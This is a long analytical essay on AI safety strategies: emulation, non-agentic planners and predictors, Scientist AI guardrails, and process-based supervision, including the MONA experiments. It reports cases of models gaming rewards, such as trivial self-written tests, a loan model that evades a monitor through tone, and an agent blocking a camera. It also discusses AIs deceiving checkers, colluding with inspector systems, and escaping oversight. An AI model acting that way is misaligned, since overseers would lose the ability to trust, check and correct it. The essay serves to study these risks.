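Bostrom has another reason to doubt that emulation should come first. An AGI designed from scratch would eventually be more powerful than any emulation, so people would still have to survive its arrival. If they built the AGI first, they would face one dangerous transition instead of two. Eth replies that emulated people would handle that arrival better than biological people, because they would think faster and their makers could choose them for ability and good character. He borrows an estimate from the economist Robin Hanson that emulations might think about 1,000 times faster than people. The argument is much weaker if emulations run at five times human speed and cost $40,000 an hour.

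Turchin thinks most of the harm has already happened, because artificial neural networks are themselves inspired by the brain and developers are improving them anyway. The LessWrong memo estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring AGI forward by about a day. The AI model Claude wrote most of the appendix that contains this estimate, so the figure deserves little weight. Still, a field with fewer than 500 dedicated researchers plausibly has little influence on AI. A crash programme large enough to produce an emulated human in ten years might have much more.

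### Why the route needs a long halt

Even if a team of emulated geniuses solved alignment, other developers could ignore the solution or misuse it. Emulated or enhanced people might invent a defence or persuade governments to act, but creating them would not by itself stop other projects. Somebody could also emulate or enhance people who want to build AGI faster.

Turchin's upload would stop other projects by force, which at least addresses this problem. But he says the main question is how to get enough time to create it, and one of his answers is to slow AGI development with AI police and other drastic measures. A police force that could prevent AGI for several decades would already have carried out the pivotal act. The upload would then only replace the officials in charge, perhaps with someone more trustworthy.

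The halt would also have to be very durable. If it had a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it would have about a 28% chance of lasting 25 years; if the yearly chance were 1%, it would have about a 78% chance. The LessWrong memo concludes that emulation would matter to the arrival of AGI only under a global moratorium, and estimates only about a 1% chance that the world will agree to one and that emulations will also turn out to be useful.

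It also considers a faster version, in which AI systems close to AGI do the remaining research during a halt and finish an emulation in 12 months. It estimates that spending $100 million beforehand would save about nine days. Those nine days would matter only if the halt would otherwise collapse just before the emulation was ready. The chance of that is at most 0.3/(12e), or about 0.9%, whatever the halt's monthly risk of collapse. Here 0.3 is the number of months saved and e is about 2.72.

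These numbers are evidence against using emulation to win a race, but not against Soares's proposal to stop the race and then enhance people. A halt needs a plan for using the time, and enhancement is a reasonable one even if it takes 30 years. Narrow AI could make enhancement faster and cheaper, but governments or developers would still have to stop the race.

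## Plans that only ask the AI for predictions, designs or proofs

A developer could also build a system with very broad knowledge that only answers questions. It might forecast events, design a machine or prove a theorem, and people would decide what to do with the result. It could work directly on how to stop dangerous AI, which brain-mapping software could not do, though like Karnofsky's tool it would lack the power to act. But people who can't find an answer themselves may also be unable to tell whether the system's answer is safe to use.

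### A planner that never acts

In the 2021 debate between Ngo and Yudkowsky, Ngo argued that AI systems could understand the world much better than people do while being much less agentic. He thought people seek power largely because of how they evolved. Our ancestors had to survive in a harsh environment and compete with one another, and because genes carry so little knowledge, every child had to learn about the world from scratch. A neural network that learns mathematics gets far less practice at pursuing goals over long periods. Ngo therefore expected AI to become strongly superhuman at research before it became so at seeking power, and he suggested using it to make a breakthrough in alignment.

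His clearest example was a planner for hypothetical situations. Given a situation, real or imagined, and a goal, it returns a plan that would lead from one to the other. Scott Alexander, discussing the debate in *Practically a Book Review* (2022), imagines asking such a system how to defeat Voldemort in the world of Harry Potter and then how to end hunger in ours. It would treat both as puzzles. Solving them requires reasoning about consequences, but the system wouldn't choose its answers in order to change anything.

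Yudkowsky asked how the planner would choose among plans. If its training rewarded plans that people approved, it would be searching for ways to win approval, and misleading people is one of them. If it ranked plans by what they would achieve, it would still be searching for ways to reach a particular outcome, and some of the most effective ways are terrible for people. He compared it to a malfunctioning time machine that outputs whatever action will lead to the most paperclips. The machine has no mind, but it would output an action that killed its programmers if that led to more paperclips. Having a person relay the planner's output doesn't help much either, because a lethal DNA sequence is just as lethal if somebody retypes it into an email to the laboratory.

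Yudkowsky conceded that a planner for hypothetical cases was a coherent idea and would be "noticeably less dangerous though still dangerous". He still worried that training a system on hypothetical problems might not produce one that cares only about hypothetical problems, and that anybody could give it a description of the real world and carry out the resulting plan. Nate Soares, who was moderating, expected some listeners to object that describing a plan is different from executing it. Yudkowsky accepted the difference but said it amounted to one extra line of code.

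Alexander points out that this system isn't trying to add that line itself, which makes it less worrying than most superintelligent AI. He thinks Yudkowsky fears that training could add it by accident, if a model that acted on its plans would score better than one that only described them. Leaving the line out doesn't protect against a user who wants an agent, because that user could add it.

Ngo then suggested that developers might train a planner to spend 99% of its effort on the problem and only 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky replied that a designer of nanomachines that spends 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators is lethal. He is right about a design with millions of details, but Ngo had in mind one-page plans, which have much less room for hidden harm. Yudkowsky answered that he could easily write a safe program that outputs a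 short plan for saving the world, namely "Hey Richard, go save the world!" Useful plans are ones that people could follow but couldn't have thought of, and he believes that whatever makes them hard to find also makes them dangerous.

He also said that every output of an AI has effects in the world. One reader of the transcript objected that this is also true of a program that plays Pac-Man, whose best strategy harms nobody. The effects become a problem when the best answer to a question involves doing something to people, and for many questions, including most in mathematics, it doesn't.

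### Whether people can check the answer

In items 28 to 30 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that people can't avoid this dispute by inspecting each answer before using it. He writes in item 28 that an AI smarter than people in some domain will consider options they would never think of, so they can't review its reasoning in their heads. In item 29, he adds that its outputs take effect through the real world, which nobody fully understands. In item 30, he argues that if people can't already carry out a pivotal act, the AI must know something they don't, at least that certain actions lead to the desired result. People then can't use their own knowledge to predict all the effects of those actions. He concludes that no pivotal output can be made safe to use by having people check it first.

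Later in the list, he compares this to showing a medieval engineer the plans for an air conditioner. The engineer could follow every pipe and still not understand why cold air comes out, because the machine depends on physical laws he has never heard of.

The weak point is the demand that people understand every effect. Nobody understands every effect of a new medicine or a change in the tax system, yet people adopt both. They usually check something narrower, such as whether the medicine works and whether it is toxic. Checking an answer can also be far easier than finding it. A computer might take centuries to find the two prime factors of a very large number, but a laptop can confirm the result in a moment.

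Yudkowsky's argument is more convincing if the AI is trying to deceive people. Ordinary tests work well for catching mistakes in the output of a system like AlphaFold, which isn't trying to hide anything, but much less well against an AI designer that knows the tests and is trying to pass them. He also rejects using a second AI to inspect the first one's work, since two sufficiently advanced systems might make a deal at people's expense.

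How serious these problems are depends on what people ask for.

### A proof that a machine can check

Of these outputs, formal proofs can be checked most reliably. In Lean, a language for writing mathematics, a fairly small program confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. A valid proof is valid even if a hostile AI wrote it, and the AI can't bargain with the checking program.

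AI systems now produce proofs like this for serious research problems. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra, a general model it had not yet released, had solved ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, each at least ten years old. Quartz (2026) reported that the company published a 249-page manuscript and Lean proofs without any "sorry", which marks a missing step. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes the company's estimate that finding the solutions would have cost roughly $2,000 at an existing model's prices. People wrote up the arguments with the model's help, and the model then translated them into Lean.

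An earlier attempt without the translation shows its value. OpenAI ran an internal model on ten research-level problems set by specialists, and reported in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. An AI that can produce long arguments for about $200 each will soon produce more than experts can review.

Lean checks that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but not that the formal statement means what people think it means. If somebody defines a kind of graph so badly that no such graph exists, Lean will accept almost any claim about those graphs. A mathematician still has to compare the definitions with the original problem, though that is a much smaller job than reading 249 pages. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI says it takes responsibility for the correctness of the proofs, even though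 the model generated the arguments.

This limit is far more serious for AI safety. To prove that a system will never cause a catastrophe, someone would have to define "catastrophe" exactly and describe the system's hardware, its users and the rest of the world it affects. A theorem about a program doesn't cover a faulty chip or a user who follows the program's bad advice. Proofs could make ordinary software much harder to break into, which would be a good defence against a worm, but they wouldn't stop a company from building an AGI in its own data centre.

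Yudkowsky more or less accepts that proofs are checkable. In the debate, he imagined aliens who would hand over an aligned superintelligence in exchange for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a famous problem in number theory. He thought a system might find the proof by combining a huge number of shallow patterns with a very deep search, without understanding mathematics as deeply as people do. Building that system would then be a plausible way to save the world, but no such aliens exist, and he sees little resemblance between proving the conjecture and solving alignment. The ten proofs support him on both points, since they show that a machine can produce important results that people can safely accept, but none of them would stop anyone from building a dangerous AI.

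### A design and a strategy

Checking is much less reliable for a physical design. Suppose an AI supplies plans for machines that melt GPUs. Alexander notes that the AI is hardly confined once people are building nanomachines for it, and that they would have to understand the plans well enough to know the machines do nothing else. They could build and test a few, but testing can miss rare faults. If a fault appears in one machine in 10,000, a test of 1,000 machines has only about a 10% chance of revealing it. If the machines copy themselves, one missed fault may be enough to cause a disaster. A malicious designer could also make the fault appear only after a certain date.

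Other designs are much safer to try. An AI might design a sensor that helps inspectors find hidden data centres. Inspectors could test it on data centres whose locations they know, and if it failed elsewhere, they would miss a data centre or spend an afternoon searching the wrong place. So few of the sensor's consequences could be disastrous that nobody needs to understand them all. The sensor is a reasonable counterexample to the idea that people can never check anything that would be useful against rival developers, but it isn't pivotal unless somebody has the authority to inspect.

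A government can't really test a political strategy. It can't negotiate the same treaty a thousand times to see how often the strategy works, and opponents will change their behaviour if they learn that an AI wrote the plan. But a strategy of familiar actions is easier to judge than a strange machine. A minister can see that a plan includes a bribe or a threat of war and refuse to carry it out, even if she can't tell whether the rest will succeed.

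Ngo offered two political examples. One was to monitor every AGI project well enough that the United States and China could work on a joint project without either fearing that the other was secretly racing. The other was to produce arguments, demonstrations or proofs that would frighten the world's most important decision-makers into slowing AI down. Yudkowsky replied that countries don't behave like that. He thought that any monitoring they would accept would be too weak once the knowledge spread, and that the AI would contribute very little to it. As for the arguments, he thought superhuman persuasion was about the worst domain in which to try to align an AI.

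He is too quick to treat persuasion as manipulation. Decision-makers can ask other experts to examine an argument or repeat a demonstration, and they are less likely to need clever rhetoric than evidence that an AI is dangerous. But a system that searches for whatever will change their minds may find something misleading before something true. People would need to check the evidence separately from the AI's presentation of it, and a frightened government might not allow time for that.

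### How a predictor goes wrong

Another approach is to ask the AI only to predict what would be observed under certain conditions. A predictive model can do this without having the plan's success as a goal. Given the first page of a research paper, for example, it estimates how the paper continues. Evan Hubinger and colleagues examined this approach at length in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023). Their main idea is to describe circumstances in which human researchers make progress on alignment and have the model predict what they write.

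The imagined circumstances can be ones nobody wants. One proposed example is a nuclear war that leaves some alignment researchers alive and still working. The model could predict the papers those researchers would write, and readers in the actual world could use them. The imaginary researchers only have to find the solution, not put it into practice.

However, researchers aren't the only possible authors. If the model predicts that a brilliant future paper probably came from a dangerous superintelligence, an accurate prediction of its text is whatever that superintelligence would write, including anything meant to manipulate the reader. The model can produce this text without any bad aims of its own. Alexander's example is GPT-∞, an imaginary version of GPT-3 that predicts text perfectly. Somebody could ask it to complete a paper that solves alignment, or ask it what a malevolent superintelligence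 would do next. It would answer both perfectly, so it would have to contain an accurate model of a malevolent superintelligence.

Ambitious requests make the problem worse. In an invented example, the model assigns a 1% probability to a dangerous AI secretly writing research, and a 10% probability to such an AI producing a convincing solution to alignment. The probability of a solution written by the AI is then 0.1%. If people working without it also have only about a 0.1% chance of solving alignment by the stated date, the model should treat a solution as about equally likely to come from the AI or from people. If the request is for a modest result that people have a 20% chance of reaching, the probability that the AI wrote it falls to about 0.5%.

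| Request | Chance that people write it | Chance that the AI writes it | AI's share of the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full solution to alignment | 0.1% | 0.1% | About 50% |
| Modest research result | About 20% | 0.1% | About 0.5% |

Hubinger and colleagues balance this danger against the risk of running out of time, an idea they take from earlier work. If users ask for too little, another developer may cause a catastrophe first, and if they ask for too much, they may get a message that the model predicts a superintelligence would write. The balance looks much better if the model assigns a low probability to a dangerous AI already existing. Acting on the predictions can also make later ones less reliable, because each strange action taken on the model's advice is evidence that something odd is happening, which the model might attribute to a manipulative AI.

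### Five uses for a predictor

Hubinger and colleagues list several possible pivotal acts, starting with AI safety research. A model might predict a complete solution, or an early model might imitate one researcher on an unusually good day. A long run of such days could be very productive, especially for suggesting ideas, designing experiments and criticising arguments. This would be fairly safe if the model imitated the researcher accurately, but the research would be pivotal only if it led to something that protected people from developers who ignored it.

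They next suggest asking what the world would look like after somebody released a particular AGI. A forecast that all is well would be worthless, because an AI that had taken over might make everything look fine to the cameras. A forecast of ruin would be more trustworthy, and might convince the AGI's creators not to release it. This is one of the better ideas on the list because it can be useful even if people trust only the bad forecasts. But the creators have to believe the forecast and care about it, and it misses any AI that hides its takeover well.

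A predictor could also compare the effects of many possible actions over the next few days. Its users might find the arguments most likely to persuade other developers to slow down, postpone a release or work together in one organisation. Long-range forecasts would be more dangerous, since a powerful AI might appear in the meantime and shape what the model predicts. Hubinger and colleagues consider even short-range forecasts quite risky. They add that users should check that a claim is true before asking how to make it persuasive. Using a predictor this way is very close to using the planner in Ngo's example, with people choosing the forecast that looks best.

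They next suggest predicting advances in science and engineering, perhaps leading to whole brain emulation or manufacturing at the scale of atoms. They admit that how people would use this technology to reduce the danger is somewhat unclear. Emulated researchers might speed up alignment, and better manufacturing might supply more computing power for better predictors. But they claim to know how to align predictors only up to the level of what people could achieve without AI. Finally, they suggest making money from predictions about other technologies and spending it on safety, or on hiring researchers away from building more powerful AI. The money would help, but it would have to pay for something that stops the remaining developers.

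They have serious doubts about how people would use such a model in practice. A rival company will probably copy the leader's successful training method, but it could ask the model less careful questions. Trying a reckless question takes almost no effort once the model exists. Even someone on the original team might ask about their great-grandchildren out of curiosity, or look up share prices for the year they plan to retire, and get an answer from a predicted future that a hostile AI controls. Another developer might turn the predictor into an agent by repeatedly choosing actions that the model predicts will lead to futures people approve of.

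Governments and terrorists might also ask for weapons. A user could describe a world in which a pandemic prevented AGI, have the model predict the virus, and then make that virus. The leading developer would therefore have to protect the model from theft, control its own staff and use the predictions quickly enough to achieve something large. Hubinger and colleagues call this one of the largest difficulties with their approach, though they remain optimistic that a safe strategy exists. If predictors are as easy to misuse as they think, publishing one would make the world more dangerous, and keeping it secret wouldn't stop others from training their own.

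### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning, has proposed a different kind of predictor. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which he wrote with colleagues, describes Scientist AI, a system that would explain the world without acting in it. He founded the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to develop the idea.

Scientist AI has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the available data and estimates how probable each one is. An inference machine then uses those theories to give probabilistic answers to questions. Scientist AI differs from an ordinary language model in what it predicts. If thousands of websites claim that a useless pill cures colds, a model trained to continue text may repeat the claim because it is common on such pages. Scientist AI is supposed to treat the pages as evidence that people wrote those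 words, and then estimate separately whether the pill works.

Asking a model whether a design is safe would remove one way a predictor could go wrong, because the model wouldn't have to write like a superintelligence. But its training would have to teach it to distinguish what is true from what people say, even on subjects where nobody can give it the right answer. If the training failed, the model might still give confident answers that reflected its sources' mistakes.

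Bengio and colleagues suggest using Scientist AI as a guardrail on agents. Before an agent acts, the guardrail estimates the probability that the action would cause serious harm, and blocks the action if the estimate is too high. A simple calculation shows why uncertainty is useful here. If theory *i* has probability *wᵢ* and implies a probability *hᵢ* of harm, the combined estimate is

*H* = *w₁h₁* + *w₂h₂* + … 

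No term can be negative, so if the true theory has probability *w*, the true risk can't exceed *H*/*w*. Suppose the guardrail blocks every action with an estimate above one in a million. If it assigns the true theory a probability of at least 10%, the true risk of any action it allows is at most one in 100,000.

The guarantee fails if the system doesn't consider the true theory or gives it a tiny probability. It also applies to only one action at a time. An agent that takes a million actions, each with a one in 100,000 chance of disaster, would cause ten disasters on average. And a neural network can only approximate the calculation. If it wrongly approves one harmful action in 10,000, an agent that tries 10,000 independent harmful actions has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through. A capable agent could improve its chances by learning what the guardrail tends to miss.

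Somebody could still turn Scientist AI into an agent, as with a language model, by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve some goal and then performing that action. Branwen's point about speed also applies. Checking every action takes time and computing power, and developers in a hurry may check only a few.

An optional guardrail isn't a pivotal act. It may prevent a careful company's agents from causing a catastrophe, which would be very valuable, but it doesn't stop a company that leaves it out or a criminal who wants to cause harm. A law could require guardrails on all powerful agents, but inspectors would have to find the agents without them, and governments would have to punish those responsible or disable the agents. This enforcement would be the pivotal part of the plan. A cheap and reliable guardrail could still make such a law much easier to pass, because companies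 would lose less by obeying it.

### Whether safety research needs an agent

The most popular use for all these systems is AI safety research, and it is unclear how much of that work requires agency. Ngo considered alignment a particularly hard scientific problem, while Yudkowsky thought it was a different kind of problem altogether. Yudkowsky would rather use a dangerous AI to engineer nanomachines than ask it to solve alignment, because solving alignment would require it to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail, both of which would also help it escape control.

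So far, AI has become useful for intellectual work well before it could do anything like melting the world's GPUs. A general model has solved old research problems and written code for formal proofs, but nobody has built the nanomachines. That fits Ngo's expectations better. However, mathematics is unusually easy to check, so these results are weak evidence that AI can do equally good work on alignment.

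Yudkowsky gave three reasons why science is harder to do safely than proving theorems. People have to understand and judge the results, the AI has to form hypotheses about the real world, and it often has to plan experiments to distinguish between them. He agreed that a system might be less dangerous than an active scientist if it only analysed data from experiments it hadn't influenced, for example results from a particle collider it neither built nor ran. But he couldn't think of a pivotal act that needed only that ability.

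A non-agentic AI could help with some safety research by looking for patterns in a model's internal activity, suggesting theorems or criticising experiments. People could also run the experiments it proposes, but they would be much slower than an agent. If a project needs 1,000 experiments, each dependent on the last, a person who takes an hour to set up and check each one would need about six months of ordinary working weeks. An agent that takes five minutes for each could finish in three and a half days. Agency may not be necessary for the research, but it is a big advantage to anyone racing against other developers.

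As a compromise, Ngo suggested an agent that is trained on experiments lasting hours or days and loses track of what it is doing after a week or a month. Yudkowsky would use such limits, among other tactics, to reduce the danger, but didn't think they would be enough. He recalled a language model that was trained on passages of about 380 tokens (words or pieces of words) and could then handle passages of about 4,000. Carl Shulman, in a comment on *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, noted that making fewer mistakes per step could have disproportionately large effects in fields such as programming, strategy and persuasion. By the same arithmetic as Aguirre's 20-step example, a system that makes a tenth as many mistakes per step can complete about ten times as many steps. Better reliability alone could therefore turn a short-term assistant into a long-term agent without anyone intending it.

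Judging the research may be harder than producing it. Ngo and Yudkowsky later discussed whether narrow AI could write papers that passed scientific review. Yudkowsky didn't think that would prove much, because he believed reviewers already accepted many papers that contributed nothing. He then found a report that three MIT students had fooled scientific journals with computer-generated nonsense. A safety technique that looks convincing and fails only on a much more capable AI would be harder to catch than nonsense, even if the system that proposed it was honest.

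People can reduce the problem by asking for work whose results they can test, such as a method that finds faults they have hidden in a small model. A successful test doesn't show that the method will work on a model clever enough to recognise the test. To show that, they would need either a theory of why the method works or repeated experience with systems close to the dangerous level, but a company can build AGI without either.

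## Plans that supervise an AI's steps and not its results

An AI could also do the work itself, provided that its developers never reward it for how the work turns out. In process-based supervision, an overseer rates how good each proposed step looks, and the developers train the AI only on those ratings, whereas outcome-based training rewards the final result. An AI trained on ratings of its steps can still have broad knowledge, plan at length and act through a computer. It keeps most parts of agency, but its developers hope it will have no goals about what happens after its next rating.

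Supervising an AI's steps would suit a pivotal act in one respect, since an AI can't learn to carry one out by trial and error. Overseers who judge steps in advance don't need any failed attempts, but they must be able to recognise a good step.

### Two versions of the idea

Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun developed one version at Ought, a research organisation that was building an AI assistant for reviewing scientific papers. *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* gives the example of the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood its parts and the deployment plan, not because they had watched a hundred similar telescopes unfold in space.

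Stuhlmüller and Byun want AI systems that people can trust for the same kind of reason. For example, to find out whether iron supplements would help a particular person, a system might make the question more specific, search for papers, discard studies with poor methods and summarise the rest. A separate model could do each step, after learning from people who had done it or rated it. They would also limit the "black-box" computation in each part, which nobody can interpret, so that little of a model's reasoning could be hidden.

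Holden Karnofsky's version of process-based supervision allows far more hidden thinking. *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (Karnofsky, 2022) drew heavily on conversations with Paul Christiano and two other researchers to work out what developers could do if world-changing AI arrived almost at once. In this version, the AI may think for hours in ways nobody can follow, as long as it does so in isolation. It then proposes a step, which overseers rate before anyone carries it out.

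The two versions are easy to confuse. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2023) says he first assumed that Karnofsky's proposal must somehow restrict the hidden thinking. He learned otherwise only after a 7,000-word exchange of comments with Karnofsky.

### One training cycle

Suppose an AI is working on a cheaper version of lidar, the laser sensor that some self-driving cars use to measure distance. In Karnofsky's version, as Byrnes explains it, a cycle goes like this:

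1. The AI thinks in a sealed environment. It can use notes and a stored copy of the internet, but it can't send anything out or talk to anybody.
2. It proposes one step outside that environment, such as emailing a supplier.
3. The developers pick a small fraction of these proposals to audit. When they audit one, they freeze the project and rate how good the step looks, perhaps next to alternatives that the AI produced from the same starting point.
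4. They use the rating to adjust the model, but give credit or blame only to the thinking it has done since its previous step.
5. If they don't audit the proposal, a person or a simple script carries it out and the model learns nothing from it, a detail that Karnofsky gives in *All of HoldenKarnofsky's Comments + Replies*, a collection of his forum comments.
6. The AI then starts thinking about its next step.

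The learning signal stops at the previous step because everything after that step happened in isolation. Suppose that three steps ago the AI sent an email that flattered an administrator into giving it more computing power. The extra computing power improves its current proposal, which gets a high rating. If credit for that rating flowed back to the email, training would teach the AI to flatter administrators. After many projects, it might be very good at gaining power without anyone noticing. With the cut-off, a high rating can only reinforce thinking the AI did in isolation, where it had no influence to gain.

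Researchers at Google DeepMind have tested this idea under the name MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The training is short-sighted, but the overseer who gives the ratings looks ahead. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an AI to choose the first step that leads to the largest total reward:

*r₁* + *r₂* + *r₃* + … 

MONA replaces all the later rewards with one estimate:

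*r₁* + *A₁*

Here *A₁* is the overseer's judgment of how much the step will help later, which she must make without seeing the step's results.

### Three tests of MONA

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, built three small environments in which an AI could cheat by using one step to set up another. In the main comparisons, ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA used the same ratings and differed only in whether later rewards could change earlier behaviour.

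In the first environment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash had to write ten tests for a programming problem, then write code that passed them. A second copy of the model rated whether the tests were correct, but ignored whether they covered difficult cases. After about 500 rounds of ordinary training, the model was cheating badly. Asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times with an already sorted list, then wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. It did very well on its own tests but poorly on hidden tests that the researchers had kept back. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but better on the hidden ones.

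A simplified calculation shows why. The researchers gave the test-writing score a tenth of the weight of the coding score. Suppose that hard tests and trivial tests are equally correct and both earn 0.1, and that the model's code would pass 60% of the hard tests and all of the trivial ones. Ordinary training gives a total reward of 0.7 for hard tests and 1.1 for trivial ones, so it favours trivial tests. MONA rewards the test-writing step with 0.1 in both cases, so it favours neither.

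In the second environment, the model summarised a loan application, then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. The researchers wanted it to ignore nationality, but they built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while income and expenses predicted it only 70% of the time. The model gained a point for each right answer and lost one for each wrong answer, so it could average at most 0.4 if it ignored nationality. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary.

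Ordinary training produced a model that scored well above 0.4 without setting off the monitor. It had learned to describe English applicants' finances more gloomily than Welsh applicants' and to use that tone in its decision. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, it did much worse. The MONA model scored close to 0.4, and the swap made no difference to it.

Farquhar and colleagues describe the first model as evading the monitor, which may slightly overstate the monitor's effect on the model's behavior. In one experiment they accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still conveyed the information through its tone. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before training.

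The third environment was a four-by-four grid in which an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it saw a box go in, but the agent could block the camera with one box and then push both in for extra reward. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the final rates for one set of runs, taken from data the team had released. With ordinary training, the agent cheated 91.5% of the time and behaved as intended 7.7% of the time. With MONA, it never cheated and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. MONA could also train an agent to stop cheating even if it always cheated at the start.

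These results are good evidence that cutting off the signal matters. They also show that rating an AI's steps is not enough, because the models that cheated also got step-by-step ratings. Some methods that developers call "process supervision" rate each step but still let later rewards shape earlier steps, so they lack this protection.

The overseer also has to avoid basing her ratings on results. In a variation on the loan test, the researchers rated each summary by giving it to a fixed copy of the model and checking whether the copy made the right decision. The model learned to cheat again by writing summaries whose tone swayed the copy.

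### Limits of the tests

Two of the three environments have only two steps, and the researchers designed all three to make cheating easy to see. They also built an auction in which two agents could collude by taking turns winning at very low prices. They expected ordinary training to teach the agents to do this, but the agents never settled on it, so the auction couldn't test whether MONA prevents collusion.

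MONA doesn't stop cheating within a single step. In the programming test, the model sometimes wrote code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer, though a penalty for long programs removed the incentive to do this. MONA doesn't guarantee good behaviour over several steps either, because a step that sets up a later trick may earn a good rating for reasons unrelated to the trick.

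In a blog post also called *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah say the method will often produce an AI that looks worse on the developer's own measures. In January 2025 the team advised against using it on the systems of the time, because people could usually detect and correct cheating by those systems. Rohin Shah, the paper's senior author, later commented under the post that the core team had moved on to other work and would like to see others continue the MONA research.

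In the original grid, approval came from an ideal strategy that the researchers had computed, sometimes with random errors added. As a first step, Heath, an independent researcher, replaced this strategy with small models trained on examples to judge which moves were good. In the best of these runs, the agent never cheated, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time.

Safety seems to require giving up a lot of performance here, but the experiment is too small to establish that. Heath gave the agents at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and ran most versions only once. An agent that fails at almost everything has little opportunity to cheat. With more training, the agents might have learned to do the task or to cheat.

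### Goals the ratings would not correct

Byrnes grants that Karnofsky's method solves the narrow problem it targets, which is that an AI could gradually become more power-seeking because power improves its results. Training would still teach the AI to make its proposals look better than they are and to manipulate whoever rates them. Karnofsky answers that overselling a proposal isn't the sort of habit that leads to an AI seizing control, and Byrnes accepts this.

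Byrnes thinks the harder problem, goal misgeneralisation, remains. An AI may learn a goal that matches the intended one throughout training but differs from it in new situations. If the AI thinks for an hour before each proposal, it will earn better ratings by planning ahead, inventing its own methods and predicting how the overseer will react. Accurate expectations about the future will also improve its ratings, because overseers prefer steps they expect to succeed. Byrnes therefore expects a capable AI to end up with some preferences about the future.

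During training, those preferences would usually lead to the same proposals as a desire for good ratings, so the ratings would strengthen them. The two might lead to different proposals only when the AI saw a real chance to escape, and a bad rating would then come too late.

Karnofsky replied that he considers this noticeably less likely than trouble from rewarding an AI for unintended results. He thinks there is a significant chance that it never becomes a serious problem under process-based supervision. He also suggested that an AI might be less likely to adopt the wrong goal when overseers rate its steps than when they reward its results. Byrnes agrees that this could be true, but says it would only make outcome-based training even worse.

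Much of the disagreement is about where the AI's abilities come from. Byrnes would share most of Karnofsky's optimism if almost all of those abilities came from imitating human writing, since people don't typically plan coups against humanity. But he doubts that imitation can produce an AI capable of transforming the world. He would rather find ways to shape an AI's motives directly, and doesn't see how rating its steps would make that easier.

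The MONA experiments can't settle this. They show that models stopped learning a trick when training stopped rewarding it, whereas Byrnes is worried about behaviour that never appears in training. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge a similar danger, that an AI could reason about its own goals and choose a single step that commits its later selves to them, even though nobody had rewarded this. They consider this a reasonable concern but don't think it is bound to happen.

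### Why the alignment tax might be unlimited

Byrnes also objects that such an AI may be useless. The alignment tax is the capability, time or money that a developer gives up by building a safer system, and Byrnes suspects that it may be infinite for process-based supervision, meaning that "this kind of AGI just plain can't do anything of significance".

He compares the AI to a strange employee. Ordinary employees may not care about a project, but they do care about meeting the boss next week. Whenever this employee writes an email, she believes that the world will end just before she presses Send and that her boss will then judge her on how good the email looks. She cares about what the email would do only because the boss may have an opinion about it. He gives three reasons why a project left to her would go badly.

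The overseer lacks the project's context. Suppose the AI is designing an aeroplane and proposes asking a bolt supplier what temperature it uses to temper its steel. This may be an excellent question, but an overseer who hasn't followed the design can't tell. The AI also isn't trying to advance the project, so she has to rate the one useful question above perhaps a million similar ones that also seem reasonable.

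In the worst case, a supervisor would have to redo most of the project to rate one step properly. If she audited 100 steps spread evenly through the project and repeated all the work leading up to each one, the audits would take about 50 times as much work as the project itself.

The overseer also can't tell what the AI needs to find out. In Byrnes's example, the AI says it is unsure how to calculate a legal limit for laser pulses and asks to buy a safety standard for $225. It may already know the answer and be saying whatever earns the best rating. Or it may be confused about something the overseer finds obvious. She can reward questions that seem likely to help an AI, but she can't tell which ones would clear up this AI's confusion. Tools that could read the AI's uncertainty from its internal activity would solve the problem, but Byrnes assumes she doesn't have them.

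Finally, the overseer will reject good steps that she doesn't understand. In the second game of its match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played move 37, which top players first thought was a blunder and later saw was brilliant. An overseer who rated moves in advance would have given it a low score. Farquhar and colleagues agree that an AI trained with MONA would find such a move difficult or impossible to learn, and consider this limitation acceptable when nobody can tell a brilliant plan from a harmful one.

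### How large the tax is likely to be

These arguments are strong, but they depend on the kind of AI. Byrnes assumes an AGI that learns roughly as a human brain does within a lifetime, with a model of the world, one part that chooses thoughts and actions, and another that learns to predict how rewarding they will be. He says his conclusions may not apply to systems built on language models and that the tax may be zero or even negative for today's AI. He also worries that his complaints have good answers he hasn't found.

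The first two complaints have a fairly good answer for language models. Byrnes treats the ratings as the only reason the AI would propose useful steps. But a language model has already been trained on a lot of text by engineers who ask suppliers questions because they need the answers, so it may propose helpful questions before anyone rates it. The ratings only have to preserve that tendency and improve it a little. This answer gets weaker as more of a model's ability comes from reinforcement learning.

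Designers can also give overseers more context. A commenter on the MONA blog post asked whether an AI that uses a computer would learn steps that look good to its judges but accomplish nothing. Shah replied that the overseer can see everything the AI has done so far, so if she wrongly approves a click on a restaurant's menu, she can next approve going back and clicking the booking link. He would also let her see the immediate effect of each action. He expected the agent to be somewhat inefficient but not useless.

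For tasks longer than booking a restaurant, such as designing an aeroplane, another member of the team suggested that two copies of the AI argue about which of two steps is better, while a human judge favours steps she can understand. The same person thought the judge would be hard to fool as long as the AI was not superhuman and its written reasoning was shorter than about a million tokens. Reading that much at 250 words a minute would take roughly 50 hours, so the judge would depend heavily on the debaters to point out what mattered.

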